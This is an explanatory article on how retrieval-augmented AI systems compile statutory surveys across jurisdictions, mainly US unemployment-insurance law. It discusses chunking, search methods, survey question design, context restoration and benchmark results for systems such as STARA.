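# Retrieval-augmented generation for multi-jurisdictional statutory surveys: how the systems work, where they fail and how they are benchmarked

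## What a statutory survey is and how retrieval-augmented systems attempt one

A statutory survey is a list of every provision that bears on a legal question, in one legal code or across many jurisdictions. For example, a survey might cover which US states let workers keep collecting unemployment benefits while starting a business. States generally pay benefits only to people who are looking for a job with an employer, so the answer depends on whether a state has written an exception into its law. Lawyers and officials have long compiled these surveys by hand. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri et al., 2026) reports that two large legal publishers, Westlaw and LexisNexis, now advertise AI tools that produce fifty-state surveys in minutes. Legal AI systems commonly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches text and a language model answers from it.

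The Congressional Research Service's *The Self-Employment Assistance (SEA) Program* (2023) contains a finished answer to the business question, as things stood in 2022:

| Status | States |
|---|---|
| Active program | Delaware, Mississippi, New Hampshire, New Jersey, New York, Oregon, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island |
| Law permits a program, none active | Louisiana, Maine |
| Not listed | The other 40 states |

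Besides the state names, the table gives a date and separates states that have a program from states whose law would allow one, so the count can be eight or ten depending on which is meant. Its notes cite the New York statute and state that the program's authority there would expire in December 2023. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Self-Employment Assistance*, an undated web page, names only five states with active programs. Black Enterprise's *Unemployment Benefits Could Help You Boss Up* (2026) reports that agencies in five states confirmed active programs, but its list has Washington in place of Delaware. Different dates explain some of the disagreement, and omissions may explain the rest. Without a date and a citation for each entry, a reader cannot tell which differences are due to dates and which to omissions.

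### Who uses surveys and what they cost

Practicing lawyers are the steadiest users of statutory surveys. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues) reports that almost every major legal research service offers its subscribers a collection of fifty-state surveys. The US Department of Labor (DOL) publishes the "Comparison of State Unemployment Insurance Laws", which helps federal officials oversee the state programs. The table above comes from that survey. Scholars and reformers use surveys too. Stanford HAI's *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (2025) describes how Ruth Bader Ginsburg, as a law professor in the 1970s, had students search the US Code for provisions that discriminated by sex, using 59 key words. The final report called its list "extensive, but not exhaustive". More recently, the San Francisco City Attorney surveyed the reports that city law requires, then proposed an ordinance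 to delete or consolidate over a third of them.

*AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) cites an estimate of three months for a thorough manual survey, and about half a dozen DOL lawyers spend roughly six months on the department's compilation. Some surveys are never finished. The Justice Department began counting federal crimes in 1982, and after two years its lawyers could only guess that there were about 3,000.

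Surani and colleagues measured the time and cost of a smaller survey of every provision that sets up a commission in San Francisco. Two city employees searched part of the municipal code for about two hours. One found 21 of the 35 bodies already known to be there and the other found 30, so they missed 40 and 14 percent despite searching carefully for a clear target. The researchers estimated from the employees' pace that the whole task would take 8 to 13 hours and cost about $3,000. Their own system, the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), took 20 minutes and used $0.86 of rented computing. That figure excludes the work of defining "commission", which city officials still had to do, and of checking the output.

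### Unemployment insurance in brief

Unemployment insurance suits surveys because every state legislates on the same subjects. Federal law sets broad requirements, and state law supplies the specifics. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026) counts 53 programs, one each in the 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands.

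The Federal Unemployment Tax Act (FUTA) taxes employers to help finance unemployment insurance, and many state provisions follow its model. It generally covers employers who pay $1,500 in wages in a calendar quarter or have at least one worker in each of 20 weeks in a year. Alabama applies the same thresholds. California covers employers who pay more than $100 in wages in a quarter, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026). Survey questions often concern such departures from the federal rule.

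To qualify for benefits, a worker must have earned enough during the base period, typically the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters before the claim. For a claim filed in May 2026, the last five completed quarters run from January 2025 to March 2026, so the base period is 2025. Many states let workers whose wages in the regular base period fall short use an alternative one, most often the last four completed quarters.

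The weekly benefit amount is what a worker who qualifies receives each week. For a worker who earned $13,000 in each of the two best quarters, Mississippi's formula of one twenty-sixth of wages in the best quarter gives $500, but the state caps the benefit at $235. Washington's formula of 3.85 percent of average wages in the two best quarters also gives about $500, which is below the state's cap of $1,152.

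An overpayment occurs when a state pays benefits to someone who was not entitled to them. The recipient normally has to repay the money, but a waiver excuses the debt. States allow waivers on different grounds, including agency error, employer error and financial hardship. For instance, Section 1375 of California's Unemployment Insurance Code lifts liability where there was no fraud, the recipient was not at fault and recovery would be "against equity and good conscience".

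### How a code is organized, and how large it is

A code arranges a jurisdiction's statutes in force by subject. The US Code has 54 titles, which divide into chapters, sections, subsections and smaller units. Section 1154 of Title 8 nests eight levels deep. A provision is any numbered unit, from a section down to a sub-item. Lawyers usually cite by section, but sections are a poor unit of measurement because some have a few words and others have tens of thousands. In the table below, the word counts for San Francisco and the US Code come from Surani and colleagues. The number of sections in the US Code and all the state figures come from Hariri and Ho, whose collection of state law dates to 2023.

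| Body of law | Words | Sections |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco municipal code and resolutions | about 16 million | not given |
| US Code | about 33 million | more than 54,000 |
| Regulations of 45 states | 268 million | 2.2 million |
| Statutes of the 50 states | 488 million | 1.8 million |

One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about sixteen years to read the state statutes once, and legislatures would amend them during that time.

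Codes are arranged by subject, but this is of limited help because the law on a single topic may be spread across many titles. Unemployment law sits mostly together within each state's code, though its name varies. Florida, for example, files it under "Reemployment Assistance". Other topics are more dispersed. Surani and colleagues found provisions that require reports to Congress in 50 of the US Code's 54 titles, and criminal offenses appear in about 1,500 sections. Anyone who reads only the obvious title will miss the rest. Keyword search covers the whole code quickly, but it finds only the phrasings the searcher thought of.

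### A basic RAG system, step by step

Hariri and Ho built a plain RAG system for state unemployment law. One of their questions was whether Alaska defines "employer" differently from FUTA.

The system first cuts the code into chunks, the pieces of text that it will search. Hariri and Ho use chunks of 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), none of which spans two sections. Neighboring chunks overlap by 200 tokens, so a sentence near a boundary has a good chance of appearing whole in one of them. A section of 2,600 tokens thus becomes three chunks: tokens 1 to 1,000, 801 to 1,800, and 1,601 to 2,600.

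The system then searches the chunks, and there are two main methods for doing this. The first, BM25, matches keywords. It scores each chunk by adding up a contribution from every query word the chunk contains. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long chunks score lower because they have more room for any given word. BM25 is fast and works well when the question and the statute share vocabulary, but it treats "unemployment" and "reemployment" as unrelated words.

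Embedding search is meant to match meaning instead. A neural network converts each chunk into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. The system converts the question the same way, then multiplies its list by each chunk's list, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A higher total means a better match. A statute that uses the term "employing unit" can therefore rank high for a question about employers, even though the wording differs.

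The system keeps only the k highest-ranked chunks, whichever method ranked them, a step known as top-k retrieval. Hariri and Ho used k = 5. They then replaced each chunk with the full section it came from to give the model more context. They also removed duplicate sections, so the model could receive fewer than five.

Finally, the system places those sections in the model's instructions, each with its title and a link, and adds the question. The model reasons in prose and gives an answer. In a second request, the system asks the model to restate that answer as true or false in a fixed format that a program can score.

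### One passage or all of them

This design is reasonable for Alaska's definition of "employer" because a single section can answer the question. Hariri and Ho checked 30 outputs by hand and found that embedding search had put the right provision among the top five results 93 percent of the time.

A fifty-state survey repeats the search for each state. If each search independently had a 93 percent chance of success, the survey would miss the right provision in three or four states on average and find it in all fifty only about 3 percent of the time. Thirty outputs are a small sample, and real failures tend to cluster in states with odd drafting, so the exact figure means little. Still, a success rate that would satisfy someone looking up one state's law almost guarantees a flawed survey. If the survey misses a state's provision, an unemployed worker there may give up on a benefit that the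 law provides.

A survey of a single code poses a different problem for the method, because nobody knows in advance how many provisions will match, and the number may exceed any sensible k. The best earlier count of federal crimes listed 1,469 provisions, and a system that fetches five chunks can show the model at most five of them. A larger k retrieves more true matches but also more irrelevant text, and it doesn't show whether the list is complete. Surani and colleagues argue that most AI research systems have this limit by design, since they gather some relevant documents and summarize them. STARA instead has a model judge every candidate provision in turn.

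Negative answers are harder still. One provision is enough to prove that a state has a self-employment program, but the claim that it has none covers the state's whole code. Five retrieved sections can support that claim only if the search would have found such a provision had one existed.

### Measuring a survey

Four numbers describe how well a system did. Suppose that four of ten states have a self-employment program. A system answers "yes" for five states, three correctly and two incorrectly, and "no" for the other five, one of which does have a program.

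- **Accuracy** is the share of all answers that are correct: 7 of 10, or 0.70.
- **Precision** is the share of "yes" answers that are correct: 3 of 5, or 0.60.
- **Recall** is the share of true "yes" cases that the system found: 3 of 4, or 0.75.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall): here 0.67.

The harmonic mean sits nearer to the lower of its two inputs than an ordinary average does, so a system cannot earn a high F1 by excelling at one and neglecting the other. Two systems that never read a statute make useful comparisons on the same ten states:

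| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system above | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Always "yes" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Always "no" | 0.60 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

The system that always answers "no" scores within ten points of the working one on accuracy, even though its survey is an empty list. Always answering "yes" gives perfect recall, but the resulting survey is also uninformative because it rules nothing out.

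For surveys, Surani and colleagues prioritize recall over precision. Wrong entries are easier to correct than omissions. A wrong "yes" usually comes with a citation, so a lawyer can look it up and strike the entry, but a missed provision leaves the lawyer nothing to check. Recall is also harder to measure than precision because it requires a count of all the true cases, which is what most surveys set out to produce. Evaluators therefore measure against the best existing list compiled by people, and any gap in that list distorts the score.

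## Writing the survey question

Two careful readers can give opposite answers about the same statute if the question does not state what counts as a "yes". Afane and colleagues ran STARA on LaborBench, a set of questions about state unemployment law whose answers come from the DOL compilation. They attributed 44 of STARA's wrong "yes" answers to faulty reasoning. But many of the 44 rested on old rules that remain in a state's code, and the question gave no instruction about such rules. A good question specifies the date, the legal status of a program, how large a difference matters, and which sources of law count.

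### The date

When a legislature changes a benefit formula, it may apply the new formula only to new claims and leave the old one in the code. Section 421.27 of Michigan's code sets the weekly benefit at 67 percent of a worker's average after-tax weekly wage, but only for benefit years that began before October 1, 2000. (A benefit year is the period, usually 52 weeks, in which a worker can draw benefits on one claim.) STARA cited this section as proof that Michigan uses a weekly-wage method. For Indiana, its answer was "yes" to a method based on the worker's best quarter, even though the same answer described the method as historical, with a cutoff of July 2012. Both answers are wrong for someone filing a claim today, but a historian tracing how states have calculated benefits would want both entries.

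Vermont is a harder case because the law has changed twice. Section 1423 of Title 21 sets the wages a worker needs for extended benefits, which are extra weeks of payments for people who have used up their regular ones. The LaborBench question is whether Vermont requires total base-period wages of at least 1.5 times the wages in the highest quarter. In the text that Afane and colleagues examined, this requirement applied only to benefit years beginning between January 3, 1988 and March 6, 1993. For later benefit years, total wages had to exceed 40 times the weekly benefit, so they concluded that the answer is "no".

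The current text, in Vermont Statutes Online's *Eligibility requirements for extended benefits*, has no date limits and requires workers to pass both tests. Its amendment history lists only one change since 1993, effective July 1, 2024.

| Law | 1.5 times highest quarter | 40 times weekly benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit years from January 1988 to early March 1993 | Required | Not required |
| Later benefit years, under the text before July 2024 | Not required | Required |
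| Text in force since July 1, 2024 | Required | Required |

If a worker earned $14,000 in the base period, including $10,000 in one quarter, and had a weekly benefit of $300, their total earnings would exceed 40 times the weekly benefit ($12,000) but fall short of 1.5 times the highest quarter ($15,000). They would have met the wage requirement in 2023 but would fail it now. The benchmark's "no" is therefore correct for the 2023 compilation behind LaborBench, but Afane and colleagues were out of date when they stated in 2026 that Vermont does not currently use the test.

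A survey question may need to give the date of the claim as well as the date of the law. Justia's *Eligibility requirements for extended benefits* (2005) reproduces the Vermont section as it stood in 2005, which still contained the 1988 test twelve years after that test stopped applying to new benefit years. In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, de Martim (2026) separates three questions that a date can raise: what the text was on that day, whether it was in force, and whether it applied to events on that day. A survey can cover both dates by asking for the law in force on January 1, 2026, as it applies to a claim filed that day.

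The collection of law must also match the survey date. A system that searches today's Vermont code for a survey dated January 2023 will find the 1.5 test and wrongly answer "yes", however clearly the question gives the date. De Martim describes the same problem in Brazil, where the constitution gained a right to housing in 2000. If a user asks whether the right existed in 1999, a system that holds only the current text may answer that it did. Similarity search does little to distinguish successive versions of a provision, because they share most of their words and so have similar embeddings.

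Lawyers who compile surveys by hand already state the date of the law they describe. According to its preface, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2021) describes the law as of January 1, 2021 unless a table gives another date, and later changes go in the next edition. The two full LaborBench prompts that Afane and colleagues reproduce contain no such date. Surani and colleagues took more care with dates when they tested STARA on federal crimes and reports to Congress, removing repealed and expired provisions from the older lists before measuring how many of the remaining provisions STARA had found.

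### Authorized or active

A statute may authorize a program that no agency runs. LaborBench follows the DOL compilation and counts a state as having self-employment assistance if it has an active program or a law that would permit one. STARA found five states that the compilation omits. According to Afane and colleagues, Maryland and Vermont had active programs, while California and Washington had only authorizing statutes. Minnesota had a program, CLIMB, that lets people receive unemployment benefits while they train as entrepreneurs. The table below adds these five states to the ten in the DOL compilation, eight of which had active programs in 2022.

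| What counts as "yes" | States added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| An active self-employment assistance program | Delaware, Maryland, Mississippi, New Hampshire, New Jersey, New York, Oregon, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont | 10 |
| Also a statute with no active program | California, Louisiana, Maine, Washington | 14 |
| Also an equivalent program under another name | Minnesota | 15 |

The status shown for the department's ten states dates from 2022, so the totals illustrate the effect of the definition and are not a current count. An unemployed worker needs the first row, because a state with a statute but no program pays nothing. A legislator looking for language to copy would want all three rows. A search of statutes alone cannot produce the first row. Someone has to ask each agency whether it is running the program, because the text of the law shows only what the agency may do.

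Minnesota's program also shows why a question should describe what a law does rather than rely on the law's usual name. The U.S. Department of Labor follows this approach in its table on gross misconduct, the serious offenses for which a fired worker loses more benefits than usual. The table includes every state that imposes a heavier penalty for certain misconduct, even if the state's law never uses the term "gross misconduct".

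In LaborBench, a statute that only authorizes a provision does not always count as a "yes". One question is whether a state has an alternative base period. Wyoming's statute allows the regular base period or any other twelve-month period that a state commission chooses by regulation. STARA answered "yes" because the commission could create an alternative. Afane and colleagues marked this as a reasoning error, on the ground that a "yes" requires the state to actually offer a second calculation to workers whose regular base-period wages are too low.

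Their reading is reasonable, since Wyoming's definition does not mention low-wage workers, whereas a self-employment statute at least describes the program it permits. But a system that has learned from the self-employment question that permission is enough would answer incorrectly for Wyoming. Each question therefore needs its own rule on whether permission is enough.

### How much difference is enough

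Many survey questions are about how state law differs from a federal model, and the answer depends on which differences count. The DOL compilation's table on employers covers definitions that differ from the "FUTA 20 weeks/$1,500 rule", so a state appears there only if it changes those core numbers. Hariri and Ho turned the table into yes-or-no answers but described the result more broadly, as showing whether a state defines "employer" differently from FUTA.

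A state can copy both of FUTA's numbers and still exempt different farm workers, household employees or nonprofit organizations. Such a state matches FUTA under the table's heading but differs under the broader wording. Westlaw's survey tool classified 41 states as different, although Afane and colleagues point out that those states follow the federal numbers. The tool was wrong by the standard of the DOL table, but some of the 41 answers could be correct if any deviation counts as a difference.

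Even the core numbers need careful wording. "20 weeks" is shorthand for FUTA's rule, which covers an employer that has at least one worker on each of 20 days, each in a different calendar week. Colorado's statute uses nearly the same words. Hariri and Ho found that Google's Gemini model read Colorado's threshold as 20 days and the federal one as 20 weeks, which made identical rules look different. Quoting the federal text in the question makes the model more likely to compare the statutes correctly.

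LaborBench's question on farm labor is an example of a fuller specification. FUTA covers farm employers that pay $20,000 in cash wages in a quarter or have at least ten workers in each of 20 weeks. The prompt gives these figures, defines farm labor, lists the kinds of property that count as a farm, and treats "any variation from these exact federal thresholds" as making a state's rule different. A state that keeps the figures but describes farms in its own words therefore gets a "no". The prompt is more than 1,500 characters long, five times what Westlaw's tool accepts.

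Partial permissions raise a similar issue. Colorado lets workers with a documented physical or mental impairment collect benefits while looking only for part-time work. Asked whether the state accepts a part-time search, a reader could answer "no" because most workers cannot use the rule, or "yes" because some can. Afane and colleagues count it as a "yes", in line with the DOL compilation, which treats medical exceptions as one category of permission. If a survey records the category as well as the answer, its readers can apply a stricter test.

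### Statutes, regulations and agency policy

Some rules do not appear in any statute. Utah, Oregon and Nevada, for example, accept part-time work searches under regulations or agency policies. The DOL compilation includes such rules, marking regulations with "R" and interpretations with "I", but STARA searched only statutes for LaborBench, so it could not have found them. STARA's "no" answers for states like these still counted as misses.

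The Oregon Employment Department's *Oregon Administrative Rule 471-030-0036* (2025) sets the rule's current wording beside a proposed rewrite. The rewrite would move the provision for people who cannot work full time because of a permanent or long-term impairment from section 2 to section 4. The department expected no change in how it runs the program. A survey that cites a regulation therefore needs a date even when the substance of the rule is stable, because the section number may change.

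Court decisions can matter as well. In its table on drug and alcohol rules, the U.S. Department of Labor cites a court decision for Kansas's requirement that certain positive tests disqualify a worker only if there was an effect on the job. Someone who read only the Kansas statute might miss that requirement.

In LaborBench, the questions can cover fewer sources of law than the answers do. Hariri and Ho report that the department's lawyers draw on legislation, regulations and case law. But the yes-or-no questions Hariri and Ho added to the benchmark typically concern whether a state has "express statutory language" on a subject. If a state acts only by regulation, the literal answer is "no", but the department's table may support a "yes", so a system can lose points for answering the question as written.

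A survey can avoid the problem by covering only statutes and labeling its negative entries "no statute found". That label is accurate, but a worker in Utah could easily mistake it for "not allowed". Searching regulations too would help, although Hariri and Ho's collection includes regulations for only 45 states, and agency manuals and court decisions would still require separate searches. Either way, each entry should show the kind of law it is based on.

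### From a description to a rubric

Someone then has to put these choices in a form that a model can apply thousands of times. In STARA, the user describes the task, explains which provisions should count, and lists the details to extract from each match, such as the penalty for a crime. The user can also add examples of provisions that do and do not qualify. A language model then helps turn this material into a rubric, a longer set of instructions with criteria in several steps. STARA applies the rubric to each candidate provision and gives its reasons. After a run, the user can add some of the results as new examples and search again.

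The value of separate steps is clear from a LaborBench question about voluntary contributions. Some states let employers make extra payments into the unemployment fund to obtain a lower tax rate. Afane and colleagues require two things for a "yes":

1. The law authorizes employers to make voluntary payments.
2. The law connects those payments to a lower rate.

Oregon's law mentions voluntary contributions but does not connect them to rates, so it passes the first step and fails the second. STARA wrongly answered "yes" for Oregon. A rubric that makes the model answer each step separately makes this mistake less likely, and Oregon's provision would be a good negative example to include.

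Surani and colleagues tested whether better instructions would improve their survey of federal crimes. When they added rewritten criteria and examples to a basic version of the system, precision rose from 0.58 to 0.76, while recall barely changed, from 0.990 to 0.987. The basic version already found nearly all the crimes, and the instructions probably helped it reject provisions that resemble crimes, such as civil penalties. But the researchers checked only 50 results for each version, so the true gain in precision could be anywhere from about zero to 36 percentage points. They also added the criteria and the examples together, so it is impossible to tell which helped more.

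People still have to decide what the rubric should contain. For the survey of San Francisco's commissions, city officials defined a commission as "any board, commission, committee, council, task force, working group, or other body". The definition covers permanent and temporary bodies, whether they make decisions or only give advice. It also lists the ways a body can be created, including by the city charter, an ordinance, a resolution or a state or federal statute.

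The officials then excluded the Board of Supervisors, which is the city's legislature, and its committees. They also excluded any committee of a commission "consisting entirely of that commission's members". Without that last exception, a commission with three such committees could count as four bodies.

These exclusions raised STARA's measured recall. The city's published list had 134 bodies, of which 111 met the researchers' definition. STARA found all 111, but its recall would have been 83 percent if measured against the full list.

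### A vague question rewritten

"Which states let people collect unemployment benefits while starting a business?" is clear enough for conversation, but it leaves all four choices open. A usable version might read as follows:

1. Apply the law in force on January 1, 2026 to a claim filed that day. Ignore text that covers only earlier claims, and ignore programs whose legal authority has expired.
2. Count a provision if it lets people who qualify for unemployment benefits keep receiving weekly payments while they start a business or train to start one. The program may have any name.
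3. Do not count a provision that only mentions such a program, that excludes self-employed people from unemployment insurance, or that lets people keep small earnings from part-time work.
4. Search statutes, regulations and published agency policies, and label each entry with its source.
5. Mark each program "authorized". Change the label to "active" only if the state agency confirms that the program was accepting participants on January 1, 2026.
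6. Record the citation, the key words of the provision and any expiration date. If nothing qualifies, write "none found" and list the sources searched.

Minnesota's CLIMB program would serve as a positive example, since a model might otherwise reject it for its unfamiliar name. Someone would need to check whether New York's legislature extended its program past December 2023. Louisiana and Maine would stay "authorized" unless their agencies confirmed that programs had since started there. A worker could then read only the "active" entries, and a legislator could use the whole list.

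## Splitting a legal code and restoring its context

A legal code is too long for a language model to read in one request, so a survey system cuts it into chunks and has the model apply the rubric to each one. A piece of a statute often doesn't make sense alone, whereas a paragraph of most other prose usually does. A numbered item may be half a sentence, a distant section may give its key term a special meaning, and the next subsection may cancel what the item grants. The system therefore has to put back the text that each chunk depends on.

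### Why a provision depends on other text

Drafters often split one long sentence into a numbered list. The opening words, called the lead-in, supply the subject and verb for every item. De Martim's example is item VI(b) in Article 150 of Brazil's constitution, which names "religious entities and temples of any cult" and their charities but has no main verb. The lead-in and the start of item VI bar federal, state and local governments from taxing these organizations. Someone surveying tax exemptions could easily miss the item because its own words don't mention tax.

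Later text can matter just as much. Under section 122 of the German Civil Code, a person who cancels a legal declaration, for example because of a mistake, must compensate the other party for losses caused by relying on it. Prior, Milanova and Schultz (2026) point out in *Chunking German Legal Code* that the next subsection removes this liability if the other party knew or should have known of the ground for canceling. A chunk that ends after the first subsection contains the duty without its exception. American drafters often write such limits as provisos, which begin "provided that", or put them in closing words after the last item of a list.

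A provision that cites another can be hard to understand without the cited text. *CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) quotes a Danish law on children whose section 201 makes the state pay for "the impartial consulting function according to section 163". Only section 163 explains that this function is free advice for families of children with reduced physical or mental functioning. A provision can also depend on another without citing it, as when provisions elsewhere in the German Civil Code rely on the definition of "consumer" in section 13.

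### Where a definition applies

Section 41.4 of San Francisco's Administrative Code defines a list of terms "for purposes of this Chapter 41". The definitions therefore apply to every provision in Chapter 41, however far it is from section 41.4, but not to the same words in Chapter 42. A system that reads each section separately will interpret the rest of Chapter 41 without the definitions, while one that applies them everywhere will misread other chapters.

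STARA uses pattern matching and a language model to find each defined term and the part of the code that its definition covers. It then links the definition to every provision in that part. When it prepares a chunk for the model, it includes only the definitions of terms that the chunk uses.

The scope of some definitions depends on context. Hariri and Ho reproduce part of Alaska's unemployment law, where the definition of "employer" is the tenth item in a list that begins with "American vessel". The lead-in limits the list to "this chapter, unless the context otherwise requires". Software can link the definition to every use of "employer" in the chapter, but pattern matching cannot determine whether the context of a particular use requires another meaning. Lawyers at the Department of Labor also overlooked some state provisions, and Afane and colleagues suggest that one reason was the placement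 of relevant language in definitions and cross-references.

### One item with and without its context

Surani and colleagues illustrate the effect of context with 22 U.S.C. § 9682(a)(1)(C), an item in the federal code on foreign relations. It covers "efficiencies or cost savings achieved or additional costs incurred" when agencies, staff and assets move to "the Corporation". Suppose a researcher is surveying provisions that require someone to send Congress a report or plan. The item identifies no sender, recipient or duty, so the model cannot tell from the text alone whether it qualifies. The table below compares the context that a general-purpose RAG system and STARA supplied with the item.

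| Added text | General-purpose RAG | STARA |
|---|---|---|
| Neighboring provisions | Item (B), on reorganizing the transferred agencies, and paragraph (2), on consulting committees before sending the plan | None |
| Headings | None | The titles of each division from Title 22 down to section 9682, "Reorganization plan" |
| Lead-in | None | The President must send a reorganization plan to the appropriate congressional committees within 120 days of October 5, 2018 |
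| Definitions | None | "Corporation" means the US International Development Finance Corporation; the "appropriate congressional committees" are four named committees |

The general-purpose system supplied the text on either side of the item, but a provision often depends on text elsewhere. Paragraph (2) helps somewhat because it mentions a plan and a duty to consult committees, and a good model might infer the rest. However, nothing in the retrieved text shows that the cost savings in item (C) belong in the plan. The words that establish this come before item (A), and the definition of "Corporation" is in another section.

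With the lead-in restored, item (C) becomes part of a complete sentence about what the President must send to Congress. The lead-in also contains a term that needs defining, "appropriate congressional committees", which a system would miss if it looked up definitions before attaching the lead-in. It also gives a deadline, which fell on February 2, 2019. A survey of duties that still apply would exclude this one-time plan, but a reader couldn't tell that from the item alone.

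Hariri and Ho's plain RAG system would restore the lead-in and the headings, because it gives the model whole sections with their titles. The model would still lack the definition of "Corporation". Whole sections are usually short enough for the model to handle. The average section in their collection of state statutes has 265 words, but the longest has 332,000, far more than a model can read reliably.

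### How STARA prepares a code

STARA's method has four steps:

1. **Parse.** Divide the code into its smallest numbered units. For the US Code, STARA relies on structural tags in files that the House of Representatives publishes. For other codes, it uses regular expressions, which are search patterns for features such as a number in parentheses at the start of a line.
2. **Build a tree.** Store the number and text of each unit, with links to the unit that contains it, the units inside it and the units beside it.
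3. **Merge or split.** Combine small related units and divide large ones to make chunks of about 1,000 words. Surani and colleagues found that provisions under 100 words often lack enough context, while those over 2,000 words tend to be too complex for the model.
4. **Attach context.** Follow the links in the tree to add up to four things: a heading with the citation and the titles of the divisions above the chunk, definitions of the terms it uses, any lead-in, and any suffix. A suffix is later text that continues or changes the meaning of the chunk.

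For example, suppose a section has a lead-in of 40 words, 60 items of 50 words each and a closing exception of 30 words. The section is about 3,000 words long, so STARA would split it into roughly three chunks of 20 items. If it stopped there, the first chunk would have the lead-in, the last would have the exception, and the middle one would have neither. Copying both passages into every chunk adds only 140 words in total, and the model can then judge each chunk as if it had the full sentence.

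Surani and colleagues do not include the text of cross-referenced provisions among the four additions, but the full system they tested uses cross-references. The parsing and the tree do not depend on the survey question, so later surveys of the same code can reuse them.

Parsing errors are hard to notice because a section the parser drops never reaches the model, and the survey has no entry for it. Singh, Tripathi and Singh (2026), in *StrucChunk*, extracted Indian statutes from PDF files and examined 98 failed searches of the criminal procedure code. Nine failed because the parser had not extracted the relevant section.

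A fifty-state survey has more chances for such errors because states publish their codes in different formats. In Hariri and Ho's collection, Illinois has 4,700 statutory sections and California has nearly 160,000. A gap this wide probably reflects both how the source divides the text and how much law each state has. A simple safeguard is to compare the section numbers the parser found with each code's official table of contents.

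In a fifty-state survey, the heading can also identify the state. This matters because neighboring states may have nearly identical provisions, and a correct reading is useless if it is attributed to the wrong state. In its LaborBench run, STARA twice answered a question about one state by citing a provision from another.

### What each kind of context added

Surani and colleagues tested better instructions for finding federal crimes as part of an ablation study, which compares versions of a system with different parts included. They used four versions of STARA, each keeping the features of the one before.

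| Version | Precision | Recall | Extraction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text with basic instructions | 0.58 | 0.990 | 0.28 |
| Plus rewritten criteria and examples | 0.76 | 0.987 | 0.32 |
| Plus lead-ins and suffixes | 0.96 | 0.984 | 0.70 |
| Plus headings, definitions and cross-references | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.76 |

Extraction accuracy is a stricter test than precision. To pass, the system had to describe the prohibited conduct, the severity of the crime (misdemeanor, felony or both) and the penalty, completely and without inventing anything.

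Restoring lead-ins and suffixes to chunks improved extraction the most, and the way Congress writes criminal statutes may explain why. A typical offense begins with "Whoever", lists the prohibited acts as numbered items and gives the penalty after the last one. A chunk from the middle of the list contains conduct but no penalty, so the model cannot reliably determine whether the conduct is a crime or a civil violation, or report the penalty.

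The precision and extraction figures come from samples of only 50, so they are reliable evidence of large differences but not small ones. With lead-ins and suffixes added, the number of correct results rose from 38 to 48 for precision and from 16 to 35 for extraction. The 95 percent confidence intervals for these gains run from about 7 to 33 percentage points and from about 20 to 56 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The final version got one more result right for precision and three more for extraction, but another sample of 50 could easily reverse either difference.

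Small samples also leave the precision of the finished list uncertain. If 49 of 50 sampled entries are correct, the true precision could plausibly be from about 90 percent to nearly 100 percent. STARA's list of 1,983 federal crimes could therefore contain between a handful and about 200 wrong entries. The extraction score of 0.76 is a more immediate concern for users, since it implies that about a quarter of the entries have missing or wrong details.

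Recall hardly changed because it started at 99 percent. Surani and colleagues suggest that adding context, like improving the instructions, mainly helped the model reject provisions that only resemble crimes.

The design of the test probably contributed too. The researchers measured recall against a list that earlier scholars had compiled by searching for stock phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned". Provisions with those phrases are easy to recognize without context, and crimes that can be recognized only from context are less likely to be on the list. The scoring was also lenient. One match anywhere in a section counted as finding it, so a version could misread several chunks and still get credit for the section.

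The raw-text version's high recall therefore does not show that other surveys can do without context. Surani and colleagues caution that relevant provisions may be harder to locate in other tasks. Finding mandated reports could be one such task, since item (C) of section 9682 contains neither "report" nor "Congress".

The recall figures do offer some support for adding headings, definitions and cross-references. Recall was measured on about 1,469 known provisions rather than a sample of 50, so small differences are less likely to be due to chance. The version with only lead-ins and suffixes missed about 24 provisions, and the full system missed about 3. But the researchers added all three features at once, so the result does not show which one recovered the missed provisions.

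### Keeping sections whole

STARA's preparation takes considerable engineering, and two studies from 2026 tested whether simpler chunks work as well. Both measured only whether the right section appears among the top search results, before any model reads it.

Prior and colleagues compared 21 ways of dividing the German Civil Code, which has about 2,400 sections. They used 525 questions from laypeople, such as when a former tenant can demand the return of a deposit. Each question had an average of 1.7 relevant sections. They measured recall at 10, the share of relevant sections that appeared among the first ten results. The table shows the main approaches.

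| Chunks | Recall at 10 | Time to build the index |
|---|---|---|
| Subsections | 0.47 | 3 minutes |
| Whole sections | 0.46 | 51 seconds |
| Small units with a short note on context written by a language model | Significantly lower than whole sections | 38 to 52 minutes |
| Small units grouped by similarity under summaries (RAPTOR) | Significantly lower | 3 to 6 hours |
| Units of varying length, with breaks chosen by a language model (Lumber) | Significantly lower | 9 to 12 hours |
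| Fixed-length windows that ignore legal boundaries | Significantly lower | 44 seconds to 10 minutes |

The difference between subsections and whole sections was not statistically significant. Lumber and the fixed-length windows did worst. Lumber has a model choose the breaks, and in one case the model separated a rule from its exception into different chunks. Section 112 lets a minor who has permission to run a business make contracts for it, but the next sentence excludes contracts that need a court's approval.

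The scoring may have favored whole sections a little, because the correct answers were also whole sections. Even the best method left more than half of the relevant sections outside the top ten, which would be unacceptable for a survey. Laypeople's descriptions of their problems share few words with the code, so a survey question in legal language might do better.

The two systems used context at different stages, which may explain why it made search worse in Germany but helped STARA so much. The German notes changed the embedding that the search compared with the question, and a general sentence about lease law can make a specific rule look more like its neighbors. STARA gives context to the model that judges the provision, and it copies the words of the statute instead of summarizing them. Searching plain sections and adding context only when the model reads them may work best, although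 neither study tested that combination.

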